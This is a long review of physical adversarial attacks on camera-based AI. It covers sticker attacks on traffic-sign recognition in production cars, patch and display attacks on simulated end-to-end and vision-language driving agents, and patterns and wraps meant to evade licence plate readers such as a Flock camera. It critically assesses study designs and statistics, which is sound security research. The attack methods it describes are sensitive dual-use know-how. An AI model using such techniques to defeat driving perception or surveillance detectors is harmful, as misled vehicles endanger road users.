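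When Wang and colleagues compared hiding and appearing attacks from the same earlier study, they found that the hiding attack could be much harder at the system level, even where the old metric had ranked it as easier. Jia and colleagues had concluded that hiding attacks were more robust than appearing attacks and transferred better. Their explanation was that a hiding attack only has to remove the features by which a detector recognises a sign, while an appearing attack has to imitate those of a particular sign. This explanation is plausible for a single frame.

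These recalculations use results from open detectors to estimate what a car would do if it had such a detector and stored signs in the assumed way. No outsider knows which detectors the four cars use.

### Whether memory explains the failures

The recalculated transfer rate of 13% is much closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars than the original 51.6% was. At 13%, about four of the 30 combinations would have been expected to work, and two did. Memory could therefore account for most of the gap between the original rate and the measured one.

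The results for individual cars show that memory cannot be the whole explanation. If memory had defeated the stickers, the one car without it should have been the easiest to fool, but it resisted every attack. The car that was fooled did have a memory, so two of the designs must have hidden the stop sign at practically every moment of three slow approaches. This suggests that the car's recognition model could hardly detect a stop sign with those stickers on it. Still, four cars are too few to establish that memory has no effect, and the logic of the two-halves example holds.

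A poor match between the surrogate and the car's own model could produce the same failures. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the appearing version of SIB on eight open detectors, with the pattern pasted into 1,000 digital scenes. The attack worked in 98.6% of the scenes on YOLOv3, the surrogate it was designed on, but in only 20.4% on Faster R-CNN and no more than 7% on any of the other six. Those tests used single pictures, so memory could not have affected the results. Jia and colleagues likewise found that their appearing attacks had almost no success on two detectors whose designs differ considerably from YOLOv5's.

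The car without memory may have had a model unlike either surrogate. Wang and colleagues could see only the dashboard displays, but recording what the car's detector reports in every frame, as Keen did with the Tesla, would separate the two causes. If the detector kept finding the altered sign throughout the approach, the sticker attack had not transferred to the car's model. If it lost the sign for long stretches while the dashboard went on showing it, memory had kept the sign on the display.

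### What three runs can show

An attack that fails in three runs may still work quite often. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of three failures is (1 − *p*)³. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/3}\approx 0.63$$

With zero successes in three runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at a one-sided confidence level of 95%. By the same calculation, the two combinations that worked in all three runs could have a true success rate as low as 37%.

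| Result | True success rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | Up to 63% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% or more |
| 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% or more |
| 0 of 29 | Up to 10% |

Together, the 28 failed combinations amount to 84 runs without a success, which puts the upper limit for their average true success rate at about 3.5%, even if the rates differ between combinations. One combination could still have a true rate of 63%, because if the other 27 never worked, the average would be only 2.3%. The measurement is therefore good evidence that these stickers rarely work across this group of cars, but weak evidence that any one car is safe from any one sticker.

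Repeated runs also show only how much results vary from one drive to the next. All the drives took place in sunshine and at the same speed. A hundred more under those conditions would narrow the limits in the table but would not show what happens in rain or at dusk.

Bringing the upper limit on the success rate below 10% would take 29 runs without a success for each combination, or 870 drives for all 30. This is probably why the team stopped at three runs per combination.

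### Reproduced attacks

The team reproduced the three attacks itself to make the stickers, and a reproduction can be weaker than the original. Later work suggests that this concern is real. Ma and colleagues, who include two researchers from the four-car study, tried to reproduce FTE from its published description. They found that the description omitted necessary details, including the range of simulated viewing conditions and the optimisation settings, and decided that they could not fairly test the attack's effectiveness. They had no official source code for SIB.

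The failure of FTE on the newer cars has at least three possible explanations. The attack may never have worked on more than a few cars, the newer cars may resist it better, or the new stickers may have been worse than the old ones. The two successes still show that the team's method could produce stickers that work on a closed product.

### Low speed

At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, the longest distance in Jia and colleagues' outdoor tests. At 25 mph, it takes less than three. If the car needs one second to store a sign, it has 13 chances at the lower speed and two or three at the higher. Assuming again that the chances are independent, stickers with a 90% chance of working in each second would hide the sign on about 25% of the slow drives and more than 70% of the faster ones.

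The slow tests may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. However, motion blur at higher speeds could spoil a computed pattern, and the car also gets fewer good views of the unaltered parts of the sign. Morgulis and colleagues' signs worked at higher speeds, but they used different stickers and an older car. Nobody has published a test of the same stickers on the same car at several speeds, which would settle the question fairly cheaply.

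### Anonymous cars and a third of the market

Wang and colleagues informed the companies concerned and did not publish which car failed. They named five models but had tested only four of them, so that readers could not identify any car in the results. This protects owners from an attacker who might copy the experiment. It also keeps owners from learning whether their car is affected, and other researchers from checking whether the manufacturer has fixed the weakness. A second team could test all five models, but would not know which published result to compare with each of its own.

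The researchers estimate that the car models they tested represent at least 33.2% of the commercial sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted the sales of whole brands, which assumes that a brand's other models use the same system as the one tested. This is doubtful for some brands, because a manufacturer may buy cameras from several suppliers or change the hardware between model years. The two generations of Mobileye cameras that McAfee tested read the same altered sign differently. The estimate could also be too low, since brands outside the sample may use the same supplier as one inside it.

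The 33.2% figure is the test's coverage, not the share of cars that are vulnerable. Only one of the four models failed, and outsiders can't tell whether it is a bestseller because it isn't named.

A press release from UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, described the results more broadly. It said that stickers can confuse "self-driving vehicles" and quoted one of the researchers on Waymo's driverless taxis and Tesla's Autopilot, but the tests did not include a driverless taxi. Wang added that anyone could foil sign recognition with only common software, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer. This fairly describes what is needed to make the stickers, but they rarely worked in the tests.

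### Appearing attacks on two more cars

In the same announcement, Wang said that memory makes it "much easier than we expected" to create a false stop sign. This was largely a prediction, because the measurements on the four cars had focused on attacks that hide real signs. The closest thing to a test of it is the work Ma and colleagues published in November 2025.

Their attack, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to produce a picture that a sign detector mistakes for a particular traffic sign but people take for graffiti or an advertisement. The surrogate was again YOLOv5. The researchers printed the pictures as posters and drove two production cars from leading brands past them, with the poster either straight ahead or to one side. One attack imitated a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. Over ten drives per scenario, the car's display showed the false sign 97%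 of the time.

Between drives, the researchers moved the car away from the site and made sure the sign was no longer in its memory. Without this step, a car that stored the false sign on the first drive might have displayed it on the next nine, and the team would have counted one success as ten. Older tests of appearing attacks on cars lacked this safeguard because nobody had yet described the cars' memory of signs.

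The difference between 97% and 6.67% is in the direction that Wang and colleagues' analysis predicts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the cars, signs and attacks also differed. DiffSign's false speed limit was also very effective against the detection models themselves. Filmed outdoors with a separate camera, it fooled the surrogate in 97% to 99% of frames, depending on the light, and an open detector that wasn't used to design it in 84%. It would probably have appeared on the dashboard even without the effect of memory.

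The same study includes a weaker attack that would be a better test. At night, the false stop sign fooled the surrogate in only 47.8% of frames. Ma and colleagues expect memory would raise this to 100% on the dashboard, but they tested the production cars on a sunny afternoon and without the stop sign.

A false sign can also appear on the display without changing how the car drives. In simulation, an older false stop sign that the detector recognised only at close range never made the car stop. A single detection is enough to show the sign on the display, but the car can brake in time only if the detection comes early enough.

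In a picture survey of 121 people, 21% thought DiffSign's image contained a real stop sign. That low share is about what the attacker wants, since the picture should not look like a sign to people. But only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so it may still look out of place.

Some studies still score attacks on separate pictures. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test of four image networks on photographs of a real 35 mph sign with RP2 patches, taken from four distances. The networks classified the sign correctly in six of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 after the proposed training. For a car that remembers the signs it has detected, the total matters less than how the errors are distributed. If the four remaining errors were spread evenly over the networks, each network would have read the sign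 correctly at three distances, and one correct reading may be enough. If one network made all four errors, it would have misread the sign at every distance.

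## Simulation and small-vehicle tests of whole driving systems

An attack that makes a dashboard display a false sign causes a system-level failure but no injury. To learn whether an attack would make a car hit a pedestrian or leave its lane, researchers use simulators, where the car can crash repeatedly, and small robot vehicles that drive at about walking pace on an indoor track.

Simulation and small-vehicle tests can both keep the driving loop intact. When a driving system steers or brakes, the next camera image changes, and the system has to react to that image. Recorded video can't reproduce this, because its images stay the same whatever the system does. *AD$^2$* (2026) describes how errors under attack can cascade through the loop. The errors can also die out, since a car that drifts a little gets a new view of its lane and may steer back.

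### Undetected stop signs that the car obeyed

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, a team from UC Irvine and Drexel University tested whether the three sticker attacks later used in the four-car study would make a self-driving car run a stop sign. They printed full-size altered signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed the approach from 45 metres down to 4. For each stretch of the approach, they counted how often an open detector missed the sign. In the simulator, they then deleted the sign from the detector's output at the measured rate and left the driving to the remaining modules: an object tracker, a planner from Baidu's driving software Apollo, and standard controllers for speed and steering.

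Averaged over the car's approach to the stop sign, the attacks succeeded between 5% and 71% of the time, depending on the attack and the detector. But in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, the stickers never caused the car to run a stop sign.

Braking distance explains much of this. A car travelling at speed *v* with a deceleration of *a* needs a distance *d* to stop:

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 mph, with firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the braking distance *d* is 15 metres. If the car detects the sign from farther away than that and keeps it in memory, it can stop in time even if the stickers prevent later detections.

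The 71% success rate for the attack RP2 on the detector YOLOv2 means very little. It is an unweighted average over nine stretches of road, and in the five furthest, beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 could not detect an unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the sign with stickers slightly more often than the one without.

Tracking and planning compensate for many of the remaining misses. The planner uses the tracker's list of objects, so the car keeps slowing down for a sign that the detector has just lost. With Apollo's settings, the tracker starts to follow an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. This memory is far shorter than the spatial memorisation in production cars, but it was long enough in the simulation. Under the attack SIB, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If misses are independent,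 the chance of missing it in six given consecutive frames is 0.096<sup>6</sup>, or less than one in a million. The simulation made misses independent by deleting detections at random. Real misses tend to come in runs, so a tracker on the road would probably lose the sign more easily.

The zero violations also depended on hard braking. At a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, a car at 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop instead of about 20, so it has to detect the sign from farther away, when the sign is smaller in the image. With this gentler braking, one of the original attacks made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with one set of tracker settings and 50% with another.

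The team then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which detecting the sign would still change what the car does. This raised the average violation rate from zero to about 70%, though the attacker needed full knowledge of the detector. At best, one redesigned attack made the car run the sign in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph, because a slower car can get closer to the sign before it has to brake. This supports the suspicion that the four-car tests made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic, since they were run at 5 mph, a speed at which a firmly braking car needs less than half a metre to stop.

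Hiding a pedestrian was easier. A patterned T-shirt from an earlier study led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned shirt in 82%. The comparison didn't include a plain shirt, so the pattern may not have caused all of these collisions, especially with the oldest detector. Still, the study doesn't show that the rest of the car will always make up for a fooled detector.

### Patches that stopped the car but could not steer it

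The Irvine team's system was modular, with separate software for each step. Many newer research systems are end-to-end, meaning that one network turns the camera image into a planned path or driving commands. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three such systems from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for complete driving programs, or agents, run in an open-source simulator of the same name. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, a series of points for the car to drive through, while Rails outputs steering and braking commands. The team knew the internals of each agent's image model but did not change the rest of its code.

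A printed patch intended to stop the car worked on all three agents. Each car stopped on an open road and never finished its route. TCP stopped in all three repeats, but a patch of random noise did not stop it.

The researchers designed the steering patches to send the car into the oncoming lane on a straight road, or straight on at a right-hand bend. The patches changed the direction that TCP's and NEAT's models predicted, but both cars stayed in their lanes. Both agents have a rule that compares the direction of the waypoints with that of the next GPS target on the route. If the two directions differ too much, the agent steers towards the target instead of following its model. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the car left its lane.

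NEAT kept to its lane even without its rules, probably because of its PID controller, Wong and colleagues think. The controller calculates the steering from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. When they replaced the predicted direction with a constant false one and switched off the rules, the car left its lane. The controller had apparently smoothed out a weak disturbance but could not correct for a strong, steady one.

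No comparable check protected the cars against a false stop. A GPS route shows where the road goes, but not whether anything is on it, so an agent has no simple way to override a mistaken braking command from its model. The steering tests covered only the two agents with GPS rules. Rails, which has no GPS targets or waypoints, may well have been easier for an attack to steer.

### A display that responds to the car behind it

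A different team, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), did steer TCP, and for much longer. In *Beyond Crash*, they simulated an attacker's vehicle that drives ahead of a self-driving car with a screen on its back. A camera films how the car behind responds, and software changes the picture on the screen to correct the car's course. The aim was to lead the car to a destination the attacker chose while it kept driving normally.

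The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against TCP and on the same number against SimLingo, an end-to-end model that includes a language model. An attack counted as a success if the car came within a few metres of the false destination. It worked 25 of 26 times on routes with one intersection and 20 of 26 times on routes with three. Some attacks failed because the simulation software crashed. The cars obeyed every red light but ran two of five stop signs. At those two, they stopped behind the lead vehicle and then followed it without stopping again at the line.

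It is unclear why Wong and colleagues' attack failed against TCP while Sun and colleagues' succeeded. Wong and colleagues used a fixed patch that the car soon passed, while Sun and colleagues used a changing display that stayed in view and corrected for its failures. Sun and colleagues describe a PID controller but no GPS rule, so their cars may have lacked the check that defeated the earlier attack. Testing the changing display against TCP with the GPS rule switched on would show which difference mattered. Sun and colleagues also report no blank-screen control for the route tests, which would help separate the effect of the pictures from any tendency to follow the car in front.

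The attacker normally needed to know the model. Pictures designed on one version of TCP also worked on two others, but these were closely related to the first. In tests on four routes, the two other versions followed between 79% and 100% of the false route.

### Pedestrians with a flower on their shirts

An attack on SimLingo shows how long an error has to last before the car acts on it. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a computed stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on the shirts of simulated pedestrians. They designed this transfer attack on an open detector.

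A single pedestrian never stopped the car, although SimLingo reported stop signs several times as often as it reported pedestrians. Two pedestrians, each wearing half of the picture, also had no effect when they stood still. When they walked alongside the car and so stayed in view, the car stopped completely in 5 of 10 runs.

The plain flower, without any computed pattern, stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, and two walking pedestrians in ordinary shirts did so in 1. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference between the computed pattern's 5 stops and the flower's 3 (*p* ≈ 0.65 in Fisher's exact test), and the difference between 5 and 1 is not significant either. The difference between walking and standing still was significant (*p* ≈ 0.03). On the open detector, the computed pattern had succeeded in 33% of images and the plain flower in fewer than 1%, so most of the pattern's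 advantage seems not to have transferred to SimLingo. The experiment is better evidence that SimLingo sometimes stops for red, roughly sign-shaped pictures than that it is vulnerable to computed attacks.

### Advice from vision-language models

Some driving systems use a vision-language model, which describes the scene in words and recommends an action. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three such systems (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) in CARLA. They used query attacks to design patches for an advertising panel near a pedestrian crossing and for a billboard beside a motorway. The patches were meant to make the model recommend driving on towards a pedestrian or turning right into a concrete barrier.

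With a patch, the models gave the dangerous recommendation in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. The longest run of wrong answers averaged six to eight frames, sampled half a second apart, so a filter that waits for a few frames to agree would not help much. Six frames take about three seconds, in which a car at 30 km/h covers about 25 metres.

The models' use of language did not reliably protect them, even when they named the hazard. At the crossing, LeapVAD still mentioned a pedestrian or a crossing in 48% of frames but recommended driving on in 68%, so it did both in at least 16% of frames.

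Fernandez and colleagues counted recommendations rather than collisions. The tests in *PhysPatch* (2025) resembled driving even less. They included commercial multimodal models, accessed through their public interfaces, but these were general-purpose products answering questions about single images.

*Off the Rails* (2026) reports collisions for end-to-end planners tested on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. On one drive, a patch raised the collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and from 8.3% to 25.0% for another, while a random texture left it unchanged. These percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, so the drive may have contained as few as twelve scenes, in which case each planner had only two extra collisions. A firmer result, taken over all the drives, is that the share of cases in which the planner DiffusionDrive came dangerously close to a collision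 rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

### Small vehicles on real floors

Tests on small vehicles add a real camera, motors and delays. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes several attacks on small research vehicles moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. Each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

Only one of these attacks was physical. A projector cast false lane lines on the floor, and the steering deviated from its normal value by 0.27 on the vehicle's internal scale, compared with 0.02 without an attack. In the other attacks, the researchers assumed that an intruder already controlled the vehicle's software. Altering the camera images inside the computer produced deviations of 0.20 to 0.42. Overwriting the steering command produced 0.72, but an intruder who can do that hardly needs an adversarial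 example. The strongest image attack also slowed the computer, cutting the frame rate by two thirds, and the delay may have caused part of the steering deviation.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure lane departures or collisions. Sun and colleagues' physical test has a similar gap. They put a phone screen on one model car and let TCP steer a second one behind it. As the picture on the screen changed, the steering turned left or right by an average of 10 to 20 degrees. But they had programmed the second car always to go straight, so it had no route from which the attacker could divert it.

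### Where a system can catch an error

The results in driving terms are as follows.

| Attack | System | What the simulated car did |
|---|---|---|
| Original stop-sign stickers | Modular | Ran no signs in the main tests |
| Redesigned stop-sign stickers | Modular | Ran the sign in about 70% of runs |
| Patterned shirt, original and redesigned | Modular | Hit the pedestrian in 47% and 82% of runs |
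| Stopping patch | TCP, NEAT, Rails | Stopped and did not finish the route |
| Steering patch | TCP, NEAT | Stayed in its lane; TCP left it with its rules off |
| Changing display | TCP, SimLingo | Reached the false destination on 34 of 39 routes each |
| Two walking pedestrians | SimLingo | Stopped in 5 of 10 runs |

A modular system has more places to catch an error, because a tracker and a planner process the detector's output before it affects the brakes. In an end-to-end system, the network itself has to resist the attack, unless engineers have added checks around it. But none of these studies tested the same attack on both designs, so the table cannot show which is safer.

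The kind of check seems to matter more than the number of modules. A tracker uses only the detector's output over time, so an attack that lasts long enough will defeat it. The GPS rule uses information that a patch cannot alter, so it works however long the patch stays in view. Wong and colleagues calculated that this rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the locations in one simulated town. Comparing the camera with lidar would add similar independent evidence.

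### From research agents to robotaxis

Simulated light does not reproduce daylight well. CARLA's lighting bleached the colours of Wong and colleagues' patches, so they switched it off for the patch, which then emitted its own colours. Even so, a patch designed without allowing for colour and lighting differences failed to stop TCP. On the one route that Sun and colleagues tested in 14 kinds of weather, their display failed to control the car in heavy rain and when a low sun reflected off the lead vehicle. The Irvine team avoided part of the problem by filming real printed signs, although they used a phone rather than a car's camera.

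The design of commercial systems is a bigger unknown. In these tests, the outcome depended on how many misses the tracker tolerates, how hard the car brakes and whether a rule can override the model. A simulation that gets these details wrong could make a harmless attack look deadly, or the reverse.

Research agents also drive much worse than robotaxis. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that only SimLingo, of the 27 CARLA agents they could choose from, stopped properly at stop signs. Sun and colleagues' test car braked hard an average of 97 times per route without any attack. Waymo's robotaxis also carry lidar and radar and follow detailed maps, while the agents in the CARLA attacks relied mainly on a camera.

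Using a full-size car brings a test closer to real driving only if the attacked model controls the car. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran path-predicting models on an Audi Q8 in real traffic and altered the data the models received about the car's surroundings. The end points of the predicted paths moved by up to about 8 metres. But the predictions did not control the steering, so every new sensor reading came from a car that was still driving correctly. A car that followed the false path might have left the road or corrected itself a moment later.

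## Public demonstrations on licence plate cameras and driver assistance

Hackers, campaigners and YouTubers have also demonstrated attacks on closed products, usually in a video or at a conference. Unlike many laboratory studies, they often test the real product outdoors, but they seldom publish enough to show how often the attack works.

### How a licence plate reader works

An automated licence plate reader photographs passing vehicles and turns their number plates into searchable text. The American company Flock Safety leases such cameras to police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations. Anderson (2026) reports in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* that the company says it has more than 5,000 law enforcement customers. The campaign group DeFlock counts more than 130,000 plate readers on American streets.

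A motion sensor triggers some licence plate cameras, while others analyse continuous video. A detection model looks for a vehicle, a plate or both. The software then crops the plate from the picture and passes it to a character recognition model, which returns the text with a confidence score. If the score is high enough, the system stores the text with the place and time. At night, many cameras use an infrared flash and a very short exposure, which leaves everything dark except the reflective plate.

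Finally, the system compares the text with lists of wanted plates, called hot lists, and alerts the police or another customer if it finds a match. According to the ACLU's *How to Pump the Brakes*, Flock checks all plates against police watchlists and also lets private camera owners create their own hot lists. Police can search the stored sightings later.

Flock's cameras capture a car's "make, color, and body type" as well as its plate, according to the company's product page, quoted in Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic*. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, quotes a 2024 company presentation on searching by stickers and roof racks "even when you don't have full plate information". A car with an unreadable plate can therefore still leave a searchable record, though it may leave none if the vehicle detector misses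 the car.

| Step | Task | Demonstration aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Start analysing or saving pictures | None separately |
| Vehicle detection | Decide whether a vehicle is in view | Bill Swearingen's wrapped Toyota |
| Plate reading | Find the plate and recognise its characters | Benn Jordan's plate patterns, shirts printed with plates |
| Database search | Compare the text with hot lists and store it | None |

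### Plate patterns and plate shirts

In 2025, Benn Jordan, a musician and YouTuber, developed patterns meant to confuse plate-reading software while leaving the plate legible to people. According to a Coconote transcript of his video, he took apart a Motorola camera made for police cars, but his lawyer had concerns about switching it on. Jordan instead built a reader with a similar camera and compared four plate-reading programs, including the open-source OpenALPR. He did not test the patterns on a Flock camera.

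Jordan printed patterns on transparent sheets, laid them over a mock plate and drove past his plate reader at about 12 mph. The software read the bare plate correctly. With some patterns, it misread the plate or its confidence was too low to register it, and in digital tests it sometimes found no plate. Other patterns failed, as Jordan said he had expected, but he didn't report how many worked or how many failed.

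If the software fails to find a plate, it has no number to store, but if it misreads the plate, it may store another driver's number. If that number is on a hot list, the police may go looking for the wrong car.

The patterns Jordan had tested were not yet invisible, although The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* described them that way. In the video, he joked about passing off a test print as mud and called the prints training data for a later model that would ideally make invisible patterns. In August 2026, Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* described a clear sticker from Jordan that people could read through, but gave no success rate. Putting such a sticker on a car is a crime in Florida and may be one elsewhere.

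Shirts printed with number plates are designed for the opposite, an appearing attack that fills the database with false readings. DeFlock The USA's *Can a Shirt Really Confuse a Flock Camera?* (2026) discusses a fashion designer's video of such shirts and warns readers not to rely on them. Many systems also check for a vehicle's shape, speed and position on the road, which a pedestrian in a shirt doesn't reproduce. The site campaigns against Flock and has reason to welcome a shirt that works, which makes its warning somewhat more credible.

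### The search for a universal pattern

Bill Swearingen, founder of the security company SIXCYBER, began with patterns for clothing. His project noRecognition uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries a pattern, gets a score for how badly the pattern disrupts a set of detectors, and adjusts its next attempt. When Wilmore (2026) interviewed him in June 2026 for *No Recognition*, he was still working mostly in simulation, with ten models, and hoped to test the patterns on real cameras by August.

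By then, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he had run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that could defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he had tried. The 31 million figure counts the attempts the program needed to find good patterns and doesn't measure how often the chosen pattern works on a new camera.

The 11 detectors in the second number were beaten with more than one pattern. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen said he had beaten every model he tested, but that a pattern that beats one often fails on others. He was still looking for a single pattern that works on many at once. An attacker who can't inspect the camera needs a pattern of that kind.

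The 11 models are five person detectors, four face detectors and two models that match faces, according to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog's second-hand summary of the project's research. None is specifically a vehicle detector or a plate reader. Some of the general detectors can recognise cars as well as people, but a pattern that lowers the score for "person" does not necessarily lower the score for "car".

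News reports made broader claims about the result. TechSpot wrote that the 11 algorithms included software used in systems "associated with" Flock readers, Axon body cameras and the face recognition company Clearview AI. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) concluded that the patterns could therefore fool all three companies' products. This doesn't follow, because two companies can train the same open detector on different pictures and get models that respond differently to the same pattern.

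The project's own simulations point to this gap. One of the five person detectors came from the firmware of commercial surveillance cameras, according to hamradio.my. Simulated clothing that covered the whole body hid the wearer from this detector in 148 of 240 trials, or 62%, compared with 90% for an ordinary open version of YOLOv5. Although the trials were only simulated, the project took sound precautions. It used people who had not appeared in the search, and it compared its patterns with solid black clothing of the same size to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the body.

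### A Toyota Yaris in front of a Flock camera

On 7 August 2026, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen presented a 2009 Toyota Yaris that he and the YouTube channel Donut Media had wrapped in one of his patterns and driven past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he told TechCrunch. Cluley (2026) reported in *An "invisible" car?* that the camera had recorded the car but its detection software had logged nothing. Cluley also said that the wheels had been a challenge and that the wrap left the number plate uncovered because hiding it would be illegal. Carscoops pointed out in its first report that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

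The video, which came out around the beginning of September, showed a much narrower success. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* gives the sequence:

| State of the car | What the camera did |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence |
| Body wrapped | Still detected the vehicle, at some moments as if the pattern had no effect |
| Body and windows wrapped | Did not trigger |

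A wrap on the bodywork was not enough, although anyone who had read only the August reports would have thought so, and a car with covered windows is hardly usable on a road. Donut Media deserves credit for showing the failure, because without it the single pass that worked would have looked like much stronger evidence.

According to Carscoops, Flock's cameras use a car's wheels and heat as well as its general shape. Printed film on the doors doesn't change the wheels and has little effect on heat from the engine. Jordan had similarly explained in 2025 that a plate reader may look for a rectangle near tail lights or a rear window. If Flock's detector had learned to rely on glass and wheels, it could find the Yaris however strange the bodywork looked. The cheek patches used against face detectors avoided this problem because they sat beside the features that those detectors relied on most.

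Swearingen said that the camera saves no photograph if it is less than 75% sure that it is looking at a car, though Flock has not confirmed this figure in any of these reports. If the figure is right, the wrap had to lower the score by little more than 15 percentage points, from just over 90%. That should have been easier than the far larger drop needed in the clothing simulations, for which hamradio.my mentions detection thresholds of 25% and even 10%. The comparison is rough because scores from different models are not on the same scale. But the body wrap still failed, which suggests that much of the pattern's effect on open detectors did not transfer to the camera.

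As with the stop signs, the wrap has to work throughout the car's approach, so the moments when it had no effect matter more than its average effect.

Swearingen's wrap can protect an uncovered plate only if the camera looks for a vehicle first and stops when it finds none. A reader that searches the picture directly for plates, like the one Jordan described, could still read the number. The Yaris test suggests that this Flock camera needed to detect a vehicle first, at least in the set-up used, but it provides little evidence about readers from other manufacturers.

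Covering the windows added more of the pattern but also hid the glass, which may itself explain the final success. A car covered entirely in plain grey film, including the windows, might have escaped detection too. Testing this would have shown whether the computed pattern was necessary. Carscoops describes no such test, although noRecognition used the equivalent control for its clothing.

The team could evidently read the camera's confidence score, which an ordinary driver cannot do. They saw that the first version had failed, changed the car and tried again. This is a good way to find a weakness, but only fresh passes with the finished car could show how reliably the wrap works. Carscoops does not say how many passes the team made with any version. Neither Carscoops nor Cluley quotes Flock on the test, so the public account comes from people who had an interest in its success.

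Swearingen launched a crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothing the week of the conference. He sought $5,000 and had raised more than $130,000 by 31 August, according to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. He keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera makers cannot train their models on them. This is sensible if the patterns work, but buyers and other researchers cannot check whether they do. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing.

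Even so, the Yaris test showed outsiders how one actual Flock camera responded to a real car, which 31 million simulated tests could not do. It also showed that covering the windows changed the result.

### Errors without an attack

Plate readers sometimes fail on ordinary cars, so a single failure on an altered car is weak evidence that the alteration caused it. If a camera misses one ordinary car in ten, it would miss three passes in a row by chance only once in a thousand times, assuming the passes are independent. The Donut Media video included the unwrapped Yaris as a baseline, but Carscoops does not mention repeated passes that would show how often the camera missed the unwrapped car.

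Published error rates are a poor substitute for such a baseline. Anderson reports for NPR that, in a 2024 analysis by a Californian police department, Flock had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts it sent to police. Jalopnik seems to have turned this share of alerts into a share of all plates. It writes that Flock cameras in Roseville, California, read plates correctly only 29% of the time, and the two percentages add up to 100. If the cameras were that inaccurate, there would be little point in demonstrating a sticker that makes them misread a plate.

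The difference is enormous, because alerts are a tiny and unusual selection of readings. Let *m* be the share of plates that the camera misreads, *q* the chance that a misread plate happens to match a number on the hot list, and *h* the share of passing cars that really are on the list. If every match produces an alert, then

$$\text{share of alerts that are misreads}=\frac{mq}{mq+h(1-m)}$$

In an invented example, a million cars, 20 of them on the hot list, pass a camera that reads 98% of plates correctly. The camera misreads 20,000 plates. If one misreading in 400 matches a listed number, the misreadings produce 50 false alerts, while the wanted cars produce about 20 correct ones. About 72% of the alerts are then wrong, so a figure like 71% is compatible with a fairly accurate reader.

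Jalopnik also mentions a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars that Flock flagged as stolen were false positives. This figure is also a share of alerts, and a false positive need not involve a misread plate, since police may have returned a stolen car to its owner without removing it from the list. The share of false alerts matters to drivers whom police stop at gunpoint, but judging a plate sticker requires knowing how often the same camera misreads the same plate without the sticker.

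### The painted wall

A test of a Tesla in March 2025 raised the same questions about controls. In the video *Can You Fool a Self-Driving Car?*, the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y at about 40 mph towards a wall painted to look like the road behind it. The Tesla drove through the wall. A second car, with a lidar made by Luminar, stopped in front of the wall.

The painting was a hiding attack without a computed pattern. Like the projected pedestrian that made a Tesla slow down in 2020, it exploited a system that mistakes a picture for the thing it shows, in this case an empty road. The paint did not affect the lidar. In the same video, the Tesla stopped for a child-sized dummy in clear conditions, so its brakes and obstacle detection were working, but it hit the dummy in artificial fog and heavy rain.

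Much of the argument that followed was about which driver assistance function Rober had used. Despite the video's title, he had used Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. He had not used Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also handles junctions and turns. Some viewers suspected that even Autopilot had been off, because it did not appear to be active at the moment of impact. Rober then released further footage in which Autopilot was active during the approach and switched off just before the car reached the wall, by which time it should already have been braking.

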